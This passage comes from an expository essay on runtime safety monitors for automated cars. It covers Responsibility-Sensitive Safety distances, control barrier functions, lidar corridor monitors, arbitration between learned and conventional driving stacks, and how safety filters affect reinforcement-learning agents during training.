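How much earlier depends on the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed one called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules of careful driving into mathematics. The first is not to hit anyone from behind. To follow it, a car must keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance is

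d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes the front car might use.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car more room to stop.

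For the running example, take a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s². The front car is stationary, so the last term is zero:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 12 ≈ 47 m

Once the gap falls below the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limit of 47 m, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it holds 20 m/s during that half second, it stops about 4 m short of the obstacle. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) would not trigger until the gap was 28 m, almost a second after the car passed the RSS limit.

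A short proof shows that this works. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen. At that moment, the car still has exactly the distance it needs to respond and stop, so it cannot hit the car in front before it stops or the gap becomes safe again. The same argument applies every time the gap becomes unsafe during the journey.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says the method's distinctive feature is a theorem that compliance with the rules guarantees collision avoidance. Researchers have also started to formalise the rules for verification, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives separate safety theorems for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two driving toward each other in one lane. Nothing comparable exists for a large driving network.

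The proof depends on an important assumption, though, and fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A cautious designer could set B very high, but that increases the required gap. For two cars both doing 20 m/s, the other values above give a minimum gap of 22 m if B is 8 m/s², 27 m if B is 10, and 47 m if B is unlimited. With unlimited B, the rear car must keep the gap it would need if the car ahead were parked, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these numbers.

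RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't rule out every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it, but a designer can prove the weaker claim.

### A hard limit on distance and a soft goal for speed

RSS lets the agent drive freely down to a fixed distance and then requires firm braking. A *control barrier function* produces a more gradual response. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada used one to combine a target speed with a minimum following distance in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014).

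They took the distance from a rule of thumb called "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. With speed in metres per second, that is 1.8v. They then defined

h = d − 1.8v

where d is the gap, so the car obeys the rule as long as h is zero or more.

As the car drives, the controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to choose the force at the wheels. It treats speed as a soft goal, which it can miss for a penalty, and distance as a hard limit that no gain in speed can justify breaking. A later paper, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), points out that the two aims therefore need not be achievable at the same time. When they conflict, the controller is already set up to give up speed to keep its distance.

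The controller keeps h from going below zero by limiting how quickly it can fall. Ames and colleagues used a fairly complicated limit. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, used a simpler one:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero. The designer chooses the constant γ.

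Suppose the stopped car in the running example first comes into view at 60 m. Then h is 60 − 36 = 24 m. The gap is shrinking at 20 m/s, but if the car brakes at some rate b, the distance it needs shrinks too, at 1.8b. So dh/dt is −20 + 1.8b, and the condition becomes

1.8b ≥ 20 − 24γ

If γ is 0.5 per second, the car must brake at 4.4 m/s² immediately. If γ is 1, the right-hand side is negative and the car doesn't need to brake. The road, the agent and the distance rule are the same in both cases, but there is a conflict only in the first.

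The next table shows what happens if the stopped car is visible from far away and the agent requests 20 m/s throughout. The values come from solving the same condition over the whole approach.

| γ (per second) | Gap at which braking begins | Hardest braking on the way to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 1 | 56 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 5 | 40 m | 8.4 m/s² |

A large γ leaves the agent alone for longer, but then needs braking close to what the tyres can deliver. A small γ gives a gentle stop but overrides the agent while it still has plenty of time to act by itself. (The "half the speedometer" distance shrinks to nothing as the car stops, so a real design would add a few metres.)

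With a small γ, the controller also corrects errors more slowly. Xu and colleagues tested their controller without giving it the road's slope. When γ was 5, an unexpected slope of 10% could push the car past the distance limit by at most 0.35 m, and the simulated car stayed within that bound. The same formula gives a bound of 3.5 m when γ is 0.5.

The hard limit works only if the brakes can meet it. Ames and colleagues simulated a car that started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another travelling at 13.9 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s. The controller kept the required distance only by braking harder than 0.3 g, the limit the researchers had set for comfort. They then added a second barrier that reserves enough room to brake within that limit. The car now stayed within both limits, but it braked earlier and followed at a greater distance. With this extra barrier, the car in the running example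 would have to start braking before the gap fell to 104 m. If the stopped car appeared at 60 m, it would be too late to meet both limits.

These controllers pursued a fixed target speed and did not supervise a neural network, but adapting them to do so requires only a small change. Xu and colleagues show that the mathematics works for a broad family of cost functions, including one that penalises any departure from the agent's command. Using that function produces a safety filter that changes the command as little as the distance limit allows.

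Such guarantees can also restrict an agent long before there is any danger. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a faulty cruise controller following another car that was travelling at 50 km/h. Without intervention, the controller brought the cars within 10 m of each other. An enforcer that could delay, suppress or insert commands kept the gap above 10 m. But it also delayed the first acceleration until the gap reached 100 m, and later blocked another at 79 m, almost eight times the 10 m minimum.

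### A monitor with one lidar

The corridor monitor that Pan, Nenchev and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich described in November 2026 is closer to something a carmaker could install. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* presents a braking system designed for hardware as modest as a microcontroller. The system has its own lidar, mounted low at the front of the car, and its own authority to apply the brakes. It receives the driving agent's planned path and returns only a warning and a brake request.

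The monitor uses that path to calculate the strip of road the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width its corners need in a bend. The strip is as long as the car's stopping distance. The monitor discards every lidar reading outside the strip and groups the rest into objects.

The monitor then uses two separate tests to decide whether to brake. The first uses only position to check whether an object is blocking the strip, so it works as soon as something appears, before the monitor has had time to measure the object's speed. The second uses motion to work out whether the object will still be there when the car arrives and whether braking has become urgent. Either test alone can stop the car, and weaker evidence from both can combine to stop it. To keep one bad reading from triggering the brakes, the monitor waits for two or three consecutive scans, a tenth of a second apart,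 unless an object is very close and blocks much of the strip.

The researchers first compared three ways of drawing the strip. In simulation, they placed a small cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path, on bends of different tightness and at speeds up to 30 km/h.

| Monitored area | Obstacles missed | Collisions after a commanded stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple parallelogram | 0% | 36.1% |
| Strip traced by the rear corners | 57.74% | 1.03% |
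| Full path of the car's body | 0% | 0% |

The parallelogram covered too little of a tight bend, so the monitor detected the cylinder too late to stop. The strip traced by the rear corners often didn't include the cylinder. The strip's low collision figure is misleading, because every trial would have ended in a crash without braking, and in more than half of them the monitor never braked.

A second set of simulations tested the braking decision, with 200,000 trials for each of two situations. When a car ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or 0.05%. When a small, pedestrian-sized object crossed the path, it missed 24.2% of avoidable collisions. It also braked in 1.12% of the crossings that would have ended without contact.

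The weak result for crossings comes partly from the precautions against false activations. Once the monitor has tracked an object for three scans, it stops using the position test and requires repeated evidence of urgency. For a narrow object, that evidence arrives only when the gap is small. When the monitor did brake for a crossing, it braked on average 0.35 s before the impact would have happened. The designers accept this because they expect the agent to deal with any pedestrian who is visible for longer.

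A rule can therefore be simple enough to inspect line by line and still miss a quarter of the avoidable collisions in one common situation. Verifying that the monitor follows its rule would not show that the rule is good enough. The tests also stopped at 30 km/h, well below the 72 km/h of the running example, and included only one other road user at a time. The researchers used recorded campus driving to check the shape of the strip, but not the braking decisions.

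### Braking is not always the safe action

A collision-avoidance system that always overrides the driving agent will sometimes do so when it should not, such as when hard braking causes a rear-end crash or interferes with an evasive swerve.

RSS addresses the first problem by holding the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. This settles blame but doesn't help the people in either car. The reason for this choice is technical. RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest, so its requirements never contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and a proof would have to consider all the cars together. Ignoring the car behind avoids both problems, which is part of why the system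 is easy to verify.

A better answer is to brake earlier and more gently. In the previous section, a driver following 20 m behind hits the car at about 11 m/s when AEB brakes hard. If a barrier function with γ at 0.5 stops the car instead, its braking never exceeds 3.9 m/s², and the same driver, reacting and braking as before, gets no closer than about 16 m. But this system begins to override the agent at 76 m, when the agent may be about to move into an empty lane. Protecting the car behind therefore means interfering with more safe manoeuvres.

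The trusted controller could also do more than brake. Sha and colleagues included a trusted controller for systems that are not *fail-safe*, which are those where a fault can do damage. Theirs had to keep the pendulum balanced, and the 777's has to fly the aircraft. The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, which may mean steering. But a system that steers has to detect whether the next lane is free and predict what the cars in it will do. Each added ability makes the system larger, harder to verify, and more like the agent it was supposed to check.

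Designers who keep the trusted part simple accept some needless braking. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system of this type, Perception Simplex, whose only override is a full stop. It brakes for any obstacle in its field of view, even one in the next lane, and can slow the car severely when the agent has made no mistake. Needless braking is a serious objection to this design, and it is strongest on fast roads with other traffic close behind.

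### The checker may share the agent's blind spots

The benefit of a second system depends on it failing at different times from the first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on this to avoid driving 30 billion test miles, and require at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object. If each subsystem missed an object once in about 32,000 hours and the misses were unrelated, both would miss the same object only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each subsystem's rate with on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which is manageable. But if just 1% of one subsystem's misses were also misses for the other, both would miss the same object about once in 3 million hours.

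Bansal and colleagues prove a related result about software, representing the car's programs as a network in which faults pass from one to the next. If the checker uses the output of any program that also feeds the agent's obstacle detector, a single fault can disable both the checker and the detector, and the guarantee no longer holds. The checker may use a program on a separate branch, such as lane detection, but the guarantee then covers only faults in obstacle detection, not in lane detection.

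One checker finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar readings, without a neural network. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the checker to be certain to detect it at a given distance, and from that the highest speed at which the car can always stop. The proof that the car can stop assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover crossing pedestrians or weather that degrades both the agent's lidar and the checker's at the same time.

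The Munich monitor has its own lidar but takes its path from the agent. Bansal and colleagues exclude this kind of link from their proof because the path already depends on what the agent has detected. The dependence is probably harmless in the most important case, when the agent misses a stopped car. The agent then plans a path straight through it, and the monitor detects the obstacle on that path. If the agent's car doesn't follow the planned path, however, the monitor checks the wrong piece of road.

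In the Tempe crash, an independent checker that tested only whether something solid was in the way would not have depended on the agent's shifting classifications of Elaine Herzberg. But according to the agent's records, she entered the car's lane only about 1.5 s before impact, when the car was 29 m away. After one more scan to confirm the reading and a brake delay of 0.4 s, less than 20 m would have remained. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 10 m/s², slightly more than the road allowed. The checker could therefore have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 15 mph, but it probably could not have stopped the car in time. To brake sooner, it would have had to predict that she would keep walking, and the agent had failed at the same kind of prediction.

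## The case for deciding priority by situation

Under a fixed ranking, the car ignores the lower-ranked system even when that system has assessed the road correctly. If AEB always takes priority, the car stops unnecessarily in the earlier bend example. It crashes if it always follows the agent and the agent has mistaken a stopped car for roadside clutter.

A third component, an arbiter, could choose correctly in both scenes by checking whether the obstacle's position, as measured by AEB, lies on the agent's planned path. Uber and Volvo adopted a rule of this general kind after the Tempe crash, when they ranked simultaneous braking commands according to the circumstances. How well an arbiter works depends on its rule for choosing and the quality of its own evidence.

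### Four arbitration rules

The simplest rule is to apply the stronger of the two braking requests. If the agent requests 3 m/s² and automatic emergency braking (AEB) requests 8 m/s², the car brakes at 8 m/s². The car then fails to brake for a hazard only if both systems miss it. But it also brakes whenever either system requests it by mistake, because neither can cancel the other's request. The rule also ignores steering. If the agent is swerving into an empty lane without braking and AEB requests braking, the car brakes, which uses up much of the tire grip that the swerve needs.

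Under a fixed ranking, the car follows the higher-ranked system whenever that system issues a command. Suppose AEB ranks first and requests braking at 4 m/s² because the car ahead is slowing, while the agent requests 7 m/s² because a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The car then brakes at only 4 m/s². Engineers can easily predict what the car will do under such a rule, which is the rule's main attraction.

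An arbiter can also score complete plans and pick the one with the most points. Suppose it awards up to 10 points for safety and up to 5 for progress, and the left lane is empty in the running example. Holding 20 m/s toward the stopped car gets 0 + 5 points, braking to a stop gets 10 + 0, and moving into the left lane gets 9 + 5. The arbiter picks the lane change, which is probably what a good driver would do. But if the arbiter's own sensors have missed the stopped car, holding speed appears perfectly safe and gets 15 points, so the arbiter picks it over braking, which still gets 10.

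A safety filter makes the smallest change that restores safety:

choose the u that minimises |u − u_agent|, among all safe values of u

Here u is the braking the car applies and u_agent is the braking the agent requests. With the distance barrier from the last section and γ at 0.5, a stopped car that comes into view at 60 m requires at least 4.4 m/s² of braking. The filter raises a request of 3 m/s² to 4.4 and leaves a request of 5 unchanged. The drawback is that the result stays close to the agent's plan even when that plan is poor. For example, the filter would brake behind the stopped car without evaluating a move into the empty lane beside it.

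### NVIDIA's two stacks

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a system with an arbiter. Its driving software, DRIVE AV, contains two *stacks*, each a complete chain of programs from sensor data to a planned path. According to NVIDIA's product page, one is a safety-certified perception and planning stack, and the other is an end-to-end stack in which a learned model called Alpamayo drives the car. Alpamayo also outputs a readable explanation of each manoeuvre, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*.

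According to the Japanese report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス, 2026), Matt Cragun of NVIDIA told an industry conference in September 2026 that each stack generates a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the paths in real time and selects one.

In an interview in techyes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company keeps a conventional stack because, although Alpamayo is very capable, "we don't know what it can't do". Unlike AEB, the conventional stack plans a whole path, so the car can follow that path when the arbiter rejects Alpamayo's, instead of stopping in the road.

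Public accounts of the selection rule differ. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a scoring rule in which the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the learned model's. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes Huang describing something closer to a switch, in which an evaluator returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA Alpamayo and the AI case for L4 autonomy*, a blog post from a software company, describes each stack as continuously limiting the other.

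These rules would behave differently in the most dangerous case, when the learned model is wrong but highly confident. A switch triggered by low confidence would leave the model in control. A scoring rule might still reject the model's path if the scorer had detected the hazard.

The production car with this software is the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the conventional stack adds redundancy and guardrails. In January 2026, the company expected to launch the car in the United States by the end of March, in Europe in the second quarter, and in Asia later in the year. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a new S-Class that also runs both stacks and that Mercedes designed to support future robotaxi services.

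There is little evidence about how well the arbiter performs. RoboHorizon reports that the CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, with 94% for protecting adult occupants and 85% for its safety-assistance systems. Those scores show that the car protects people well in a crash and does well in standard tests of its assistance features, but they don't isolate the arbiter's choices. Judging those choices would require figures on how often the two paths disagree and how often the arbiter picks the worse one. NVIDIA's safety report of March 2025 describes planning software that finds and scores a set of trajectories, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo, but neither document gives such figures or states the arbiter's rule.

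### Sending information in both directions

An arbiter that compares finished plans can only choose between them. If the two systems exchange evidence earlier, the agent may be able to correct its plan before there is a conflict to settle. Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex around this exchange. The learned layer sends lane boundaries to the safety layer, and the safety layer sends back constraints such as the positions of obstacles that it has verified by lidar. The car's action then comes from a short procedure:

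1. The safety layer checks the agent's proposed action. If the action satisfies the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
2. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the agent the constraints and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it.
3. If the new plan fails too, the safety layer brakes.

The car follows the agent only when the agent's plan has passed the safety check, and otherwise takes an action that the safety layer has already verified. The car is therefore always safe, however unreliable the agent is, if the check never passes an unsafe plan and a safe action is always available.

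In the running example, suppose the agent has missed the stopped car and the safety layer reports it at 60 m. If the agent needs half a second to produce a new plan, 50 m remain and the car can stop at 4 m/s², or change lanes if there is room. If it needs two seconds, AEB triggers before the new plan is ready. The exchange is useful only when the safety layer detects the obstacle early and the agent replans quickly.

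Lane boundaries address a different problem. The earlier Perception Simplex brakes for any obstacle in view, so it makes needless stops. With lane information, the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded a learned agent's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, to reproduce the behaviour of an agent that had missed it. When the obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, because emergency braking stopped it in the others. With lane information, it finished seven of ten. Neither version hit anything. The extra caution still slowed the car, with completed runs taking about 15 s, compared with 10.5 s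 for the agent alone.

Ten runs per design is a small sample, though a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The test also assumed correct lane detection. If the software wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the car coasts toward something it should be braking for.

When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the learned agent crashed in every CARLA run without a safety system. Both safety designs stopped the car every time, and it never finished the route. That failure was close to inevitable, because the agent had no way to accept constraints and the researchers ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car.

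They therefore tested the other half of the exchange in nuPlan, a simulator whose planner does accept constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. In those runs, the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake, so the constraints arrived in time for the planner to adjust the path.

The contrast with CARLA supports the idea that early replanning can replace an emergency stop, but it is not a controlled comparison. The tests in the two simulators used different agents. Bansal and colleagues also give no result for the nuPlan planner without the constraints, so some of the 29 successes might have happened without them. No one has yet shown both directions of the exchange working in one car. The CARLA tests used only the lane information, and the nuPlan tests used only the constraints.

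### When a braking request loses

A scoring rule can also discard a correct request to brake. *AutoAgent0* (2026), from researchers at UCLA, CMU, UT Dallas and Stanford, includes an example. The paper compares methods of supervising a learned agent called SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of unusual driving situations. Six of these methods used the same arbitration rule, under which a correction replaced the agent's plan only if it passed a check and scored higher than the plan. The score covers collisions, staying on the drivable road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress.

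In one run, animals cross in front of the car. A monitor using the RSS distance rule requests braking, but the car follows the agent's own plan because it has a higher score. The car brakes later and still collides. The monitor detected the danger but had no authority to act on it. A score that rewards progress always penalizes braking, so a braking plan can win only if the scorer predicts enough danger to outweigh the delay.

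Over 160 routes, adding the RSS monitor raised the average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. All six methods had lower success rates than the agent alone. Lost arbitration explains only part of this. In another run, a different method braked in time but then left the car stuck until the simulation timed out.

AutoAgent0 checks each plan against a threshold instead of comparing it with a rival plan. It rejects any plan that falls below a minimum score or fails any of several fixed conditions, even when it has no better one. It then brakes or looks for a recovery manoeuvre. A vision-language model (software that interprets images and reasons in text), by default Anthropic's Opus 5, selects a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or passing on one side, and the car carries it out only if it passes the same check. In the run with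 the animals, AutoAgent0 held the car still until they had crossed.

The researchers added the parts one at a time, which helps to separate the effect of checking plans from everything else:

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus the check, with braking as the fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus correction of missed and false detections | 74.0% | 0.050 |
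| Plus recovery manoeuvres (the full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, though cars completed slightly fewer routes. Better detection then improved both figures. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collision rate, because moving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The version without recovery is better for a designer whose main concern is crashes.

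Checking a batch of plans took 0.08 s on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 m. Choosing a recovery manoeuvre takes seconds, and the same car travels 40 m in two seconds. The check could plausibly run before an emergency, while the recovery step suits a car that has already slowed or stopped.

### Checking whether the trip can still succeed

An arbiter can also account for effects beyond the next few seconds. A swerve around a stopped vehicle may be safe but leave the car in the wrong lane for its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposed a monitor that checks for both safety and route failures before the car acts on a high-level command.

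The monitor simulates the command several steps ahead. At each step it checks the distance to obstacles, the time to collision and the margin to the road's edge. It also checks whether the car can still pass its required checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. If any predicted step fails any of these checks, the car follows its lane and slows down instead.

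Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simple motorway simulator by feeding the car faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint. Over 108 runs per method, the car completed its mission 44% of the time without a monitor and 73% of the time with the new one. The rate was also 44% with a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults because it checked only for local danger. In a smaller test with a learned agent, the new monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

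Predicting four steps ahead instead of one cut the number of times the monitor triggered the fallback from about 17 to about five per run, and raised the share of missions completed from 52% to 72%. But it also rejected 8% of good commands in runs without faults, so it would sometimes create a conflict where there had been none.

The remaining failures came mostly from weak recovery, so an arbiter needs a good replacement plan even when it correctly rejects a bad one. The fallback activated in all 30 failed missions but was not enough, and 24 of those missions also breached the local safety limits.

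The rule also needs a clear order of priority before it can settle conflicts over braking. Tsai and Hariri reject a safe command that ruins the trip just as firmly as an unsafe one. Treating the two alike works for route decisions, where the car usually has another option. But if only hard braking can prevent a crash, the arbiter must allow it even when the car will miss its exit.

### The arbiter as a single point of failure

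The strongest objection to an arbiter is that it undoes the benefit of having two systems. If every command passes through one component, a mistake there can block the correct command, as happened with the animals in the AutoAgent0 tests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 100,000 hazardous situations the agent is wrong 100 times and AEB is wrong 1,000 times, with unrelated errors. Both would be wrong in about one situation, only the agent in 99, and only AEB in 999, so the two would disagree 1,098 times. A car that always followed the agent would choose wrongly in 99 of those disagreements, or 9%. An arbiter therefore helps only if it errs in fewer than 9% of disagreements, assuming all errors are equally serious. The better one system is than the other, the harder it is for an arbiter to help, and disagreements are likely to occur in the most confusing scenes.

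Synergistic Simplex answers the objection by making the arbiter's task much simpler. The arbiter checks whether a plan satisfies a fixed set of constraints and doesn't have to decide which system has the better plan. Engineers can verify a check that small. If no plan passes, the car brakes. The arbiter is still a single point of failure, but engineers can examine it thoroughly, which they can't do with a scorer that weighs comfort and progress against danger.

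Sharing information weakens this answer a little. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone makes the car's final plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is then

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If these chances are 30%, 50% and 40%, the result is 44%. It would be 30% if the safety layer accepted no input from the agent, and 65% with no safety layer at all. Accepting some input gives up some protection in a double failure in return for fewer needless stops.

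A double failure may also be more common than the design assumes. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, but in their CARLA tests both outputs came from one end-to-end network. If the two outputs share internal layers, an error in those layers could corrupt both, and the safety guarantee would no longer hold.

Hardware raises the same problem. RoboHorizon reports that the CLA runs both stacks on a single NVIDIA Orin chip, so a failure of that chip could disable both. NVIDIA's safety report states that Orin meets ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard, for design errors, but only the less demanding ASIL B for random hardware faults. The report also notes that a system can be hazardous while working as designed. Certified hardware makes the arbiter's software or chip less likely to fail, but it doesn't improve the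 arbiter's choices.

A designer can limit the damage from a bad choice by letting AEB bypass the arbiter and control the brakes directly in the last second or so before an impact. If the arbiter wrongly picks the agent's plan, the car loses its chance to brake early and gently but can still make an emergency stop. The drawback is that AEB's late false activations also reach the brakes, even during a swerve that the arbiter was right to allow.

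## The case for training the driving agent to fit the safety system

An arbiter intervenes only when the two systems' commands differ. If the driving agent learns to drive in a car whose collision-avoidance system is already running, it can learn which commands lead to an override and stop proposing them. The car still needs a priority rule for when the collision-avoidance system must override the agent, but that rule should seldom apply.

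Engineers usually train such an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to earn more reward over time. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations with safety filters, not factory AEB, and much of it concerns drones and humanoid robots.

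### How chattering starts

Suppose engineers train an agent without AEB and add AEB afterwards. The agent's target speed is 20 m/s, and it gives too little weight to a car ahead travelling at 15 m/s. AEB triggers when the time to collision falls to 1.4 s, and the brakes respond at once.

1. The gap closes at 5 m/s. When it reaches 7 m, AEB brakes at 7 m/s².
2. After 0.7 s both cars are doing 15 m/s, 5.2 m apart. The gap has stopped closing, so AEB releases the brakes.
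3. The agent's car is now 5 m/s below its target speed, so the agent accelerates at 2 m/s². After 1.3 s the time to collision is down to 1.4 s again, and AEB brakes.
4. The next cycle starts from a gap of 3.1 m, and the agent accelerates for only 0.9 s before AEB brakes. The one after that starts from 2.2 m and allows 0.6 s.

The car lurches as the agent accelerates and automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows it down, and it gets closer to the car in front each time. AEB is working as intended. The agent repeats its mistake because nothing in its training linked accelerating in this situation with being slowed down again.

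Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight slightly larger than the space its filter allowed, so the path kept leading it into the boundary. A measure of how abruptly the commands changed averaged 16.4 for an agent trained without the filter, though it varied widely between runs. Training with the filter and a moderate penalty on corrections reduced this measure to 7.5, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 3.8.

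Penalizing the agent during training, instead of using the filter, also solved the problem. An agent trained this way lost reward whenever it left the permitted space. Its figure was 4.7, and with the filter on it scored within 2% of the best filter-trained agent. But during training it broke the limits in 67% of steps, compared with 0.2% for the agents that trained with the filter. That difference matters a great deal if any of the training takes place in a real vehicle.

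The same pattern appears in hardware. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot reach for a point inside a zone that its filter prevented it from entering. The filter held the hand back, which left a position error, and the agent responded by reaching again. In five of ten trials, the robot thrashed so violently that an operator had to stop it.

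### Why an override may teach the agent nothing

Including the filter in training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the agent learns from the results of the command the car carried out, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

In the running example, the stopped car comes into view 60 m ahead. At that moment the distance filter from earlier, with γ at 0.5, requires at least 4.4 m/s² of braking and raises any weaker request to that value. The agent is meant to hold the lane speed of 20 m/s, so its assumed reward is 10 points minus one for each m/s it has lost after half a second. The last column shows this reward minus a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the filter's correction.

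| Braking the agent proposes | Braking the car applies | Speed after 0.5 s | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 17.8 m/s | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 17.8 m/s | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 17.8 m/s | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 4.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 17.8 m/s | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 17.5 m/s | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Without the penalty, the agent gets the same reward for proposing no braking as for proposing the right amount, so it has no incentive to change and the filter will have to correct it every time.

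Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Many learning algorithms include a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and they improve the policy by moving it in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Across the blocked proposals an accurate critic is flat, so there is no direction to move in. (An inaccurate critic may happen to slope the right way, which is one reason the problem is sometimes milder in practice.)

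Aliasing can also make the car drive worse. When the agent controls only braking, every blocked proposal in the table leads to the same sensible result. But if it also controls steering, its proposals can get stuck at an unsafe action whose nearest safe alternative isn't the best one. In an illustration with a simulated drone, Markgraf and colleagues updated a policy 50 times, and its proposals never reached the safe region. Even after correction, they missed the best safe action.

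The penalty restores the slope, because a proposal nearer to the safe value now gets a higher reward. A fixed penalty for each override would not do this, because it would lower the first three rewards by the same amount and leave them equal. The weight of the penalty needs some care, though, since the agent is now partly pursuing a different goal. In the drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best score, 214 out of a possible 250, with a weight of 1. At a weight of 100, the score fell to 202.

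Another remedy is to replace the abrupt override with a gradual one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a group that includes Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, mix the two commands:

executed command = (1 − λ) × agent's command + λ × safe command

Here λ rises from 0, when the car is well clear of danger, to 1 at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the safe command is to brake at 8 m/s² and λ is 0.25. If the agent proposes no braking, the car brakes at 2 m/s², and if it proposes 2 m/s², the car brakes at 3.5 m/s². Different proposals now have different results, so the agent can learn from them.

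One test used a simulated cart balancing a pole. The safe controller always returned the cart to the centre, while the agent's target was up to 20 cm away. With abrupt switching and a target 10 or 20 cm off centre, the rate of overrides stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller. On a simulated drone, blending scored 741 with no violations, while abrupt switching scored 17.5 with an average of 50 violations. Abrupt switching did slightly better on a simpler task, controlling blood glucose. None of these systems is a car, and blending has an obvious drawback on the road, because it alters the agent's commands well before an emergency.

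### A proof that a filter need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a safety filter need not make an agent worse at its task. Many researchers have assumed that filters do so by hindering learning and ruling out high-reward actions.

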